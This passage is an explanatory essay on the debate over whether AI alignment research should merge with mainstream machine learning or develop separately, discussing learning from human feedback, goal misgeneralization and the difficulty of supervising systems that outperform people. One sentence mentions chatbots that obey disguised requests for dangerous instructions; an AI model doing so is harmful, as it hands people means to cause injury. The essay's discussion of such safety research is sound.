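People in the field also disagree about which outcome to hope for. Those who favour integration with machine learning point out that safety research is useless unless the people who build AI systems apply it. Some of them fear a repeat of cybersecurity, where programmers often build insecure software and leave separate specialists to patch it. Their best example of success is learning from human feedback, which spread to most of the leading chatbots because ordinary engineers adopted it.

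Transformer argues that AI safety is so close-knit that a few ideas dominate without enough outside criticism. It says researchers have gained speed by avoiding peer review and formal credentials, but have given up some of the trust that other scientists enjoy. That loss of trust matters more if they hope to persuade governments to restrict a profitable industry.

*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* argues for separation. Its author once tried hard to explain alignment in terms that machine learning researchers would accept, and now considers this largely a mistake. Alignment researchers sometimes confused themselves by adapting their concepts to answer small objections from machine learning researchers. For example, the term "goal misgeneralization" suggests that a system has learned the wrong lesson from its training, but the author thinks the deeper problem is that training examples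 often don't determine a single right lesson. On this view, new ideas like this need time to develop before sceptics examine them.

The post concedes that machine learning researchers make alignment researchers more precise and better informed about earlier work. It also accepts that some translations may have helped, such as Owain Evans's experiments on what models infer from facts scattered through their training data. One reader replied that ordinary safety work at companies had done more good than some of the newer ideas the post admires, which he called impossible to disprove. Another thought the post would encourage people to split into camps.

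Its examples are also mostly concepts that later proved useful. Judging whether isolation helps requires knowing how many of the ideas that machine learning researchers rejected deserved rejection. Transformer mentions one idea that may have, the claim on LessWrong that AI systems will be "rational agents", which it describes as unsubstantiated.

Separatists can also cite learning from human feedback, because companies adopted the method without solving the harder problem of supervising systems that outperform people. Some safety researchers go further and say the method did harm by making chatbots good enough to sell, which drew more money into AI. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing in part that researchers needed basic methods before they could make much progress on harder problems.

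The case for integration is strongest for failures that companies can measure and want to fix, such as chatbots that obey disguised requests for dangerous instructions. It is much weaker for problems without a benchmark. A doctoral student could spend four years studying how to supervise a system whose work nobody can check and produce little that a machine learning conference would accept. For her to study it anyway, someone outside machine learning will probably have to pay her, and someone will have to hire her afterwards.
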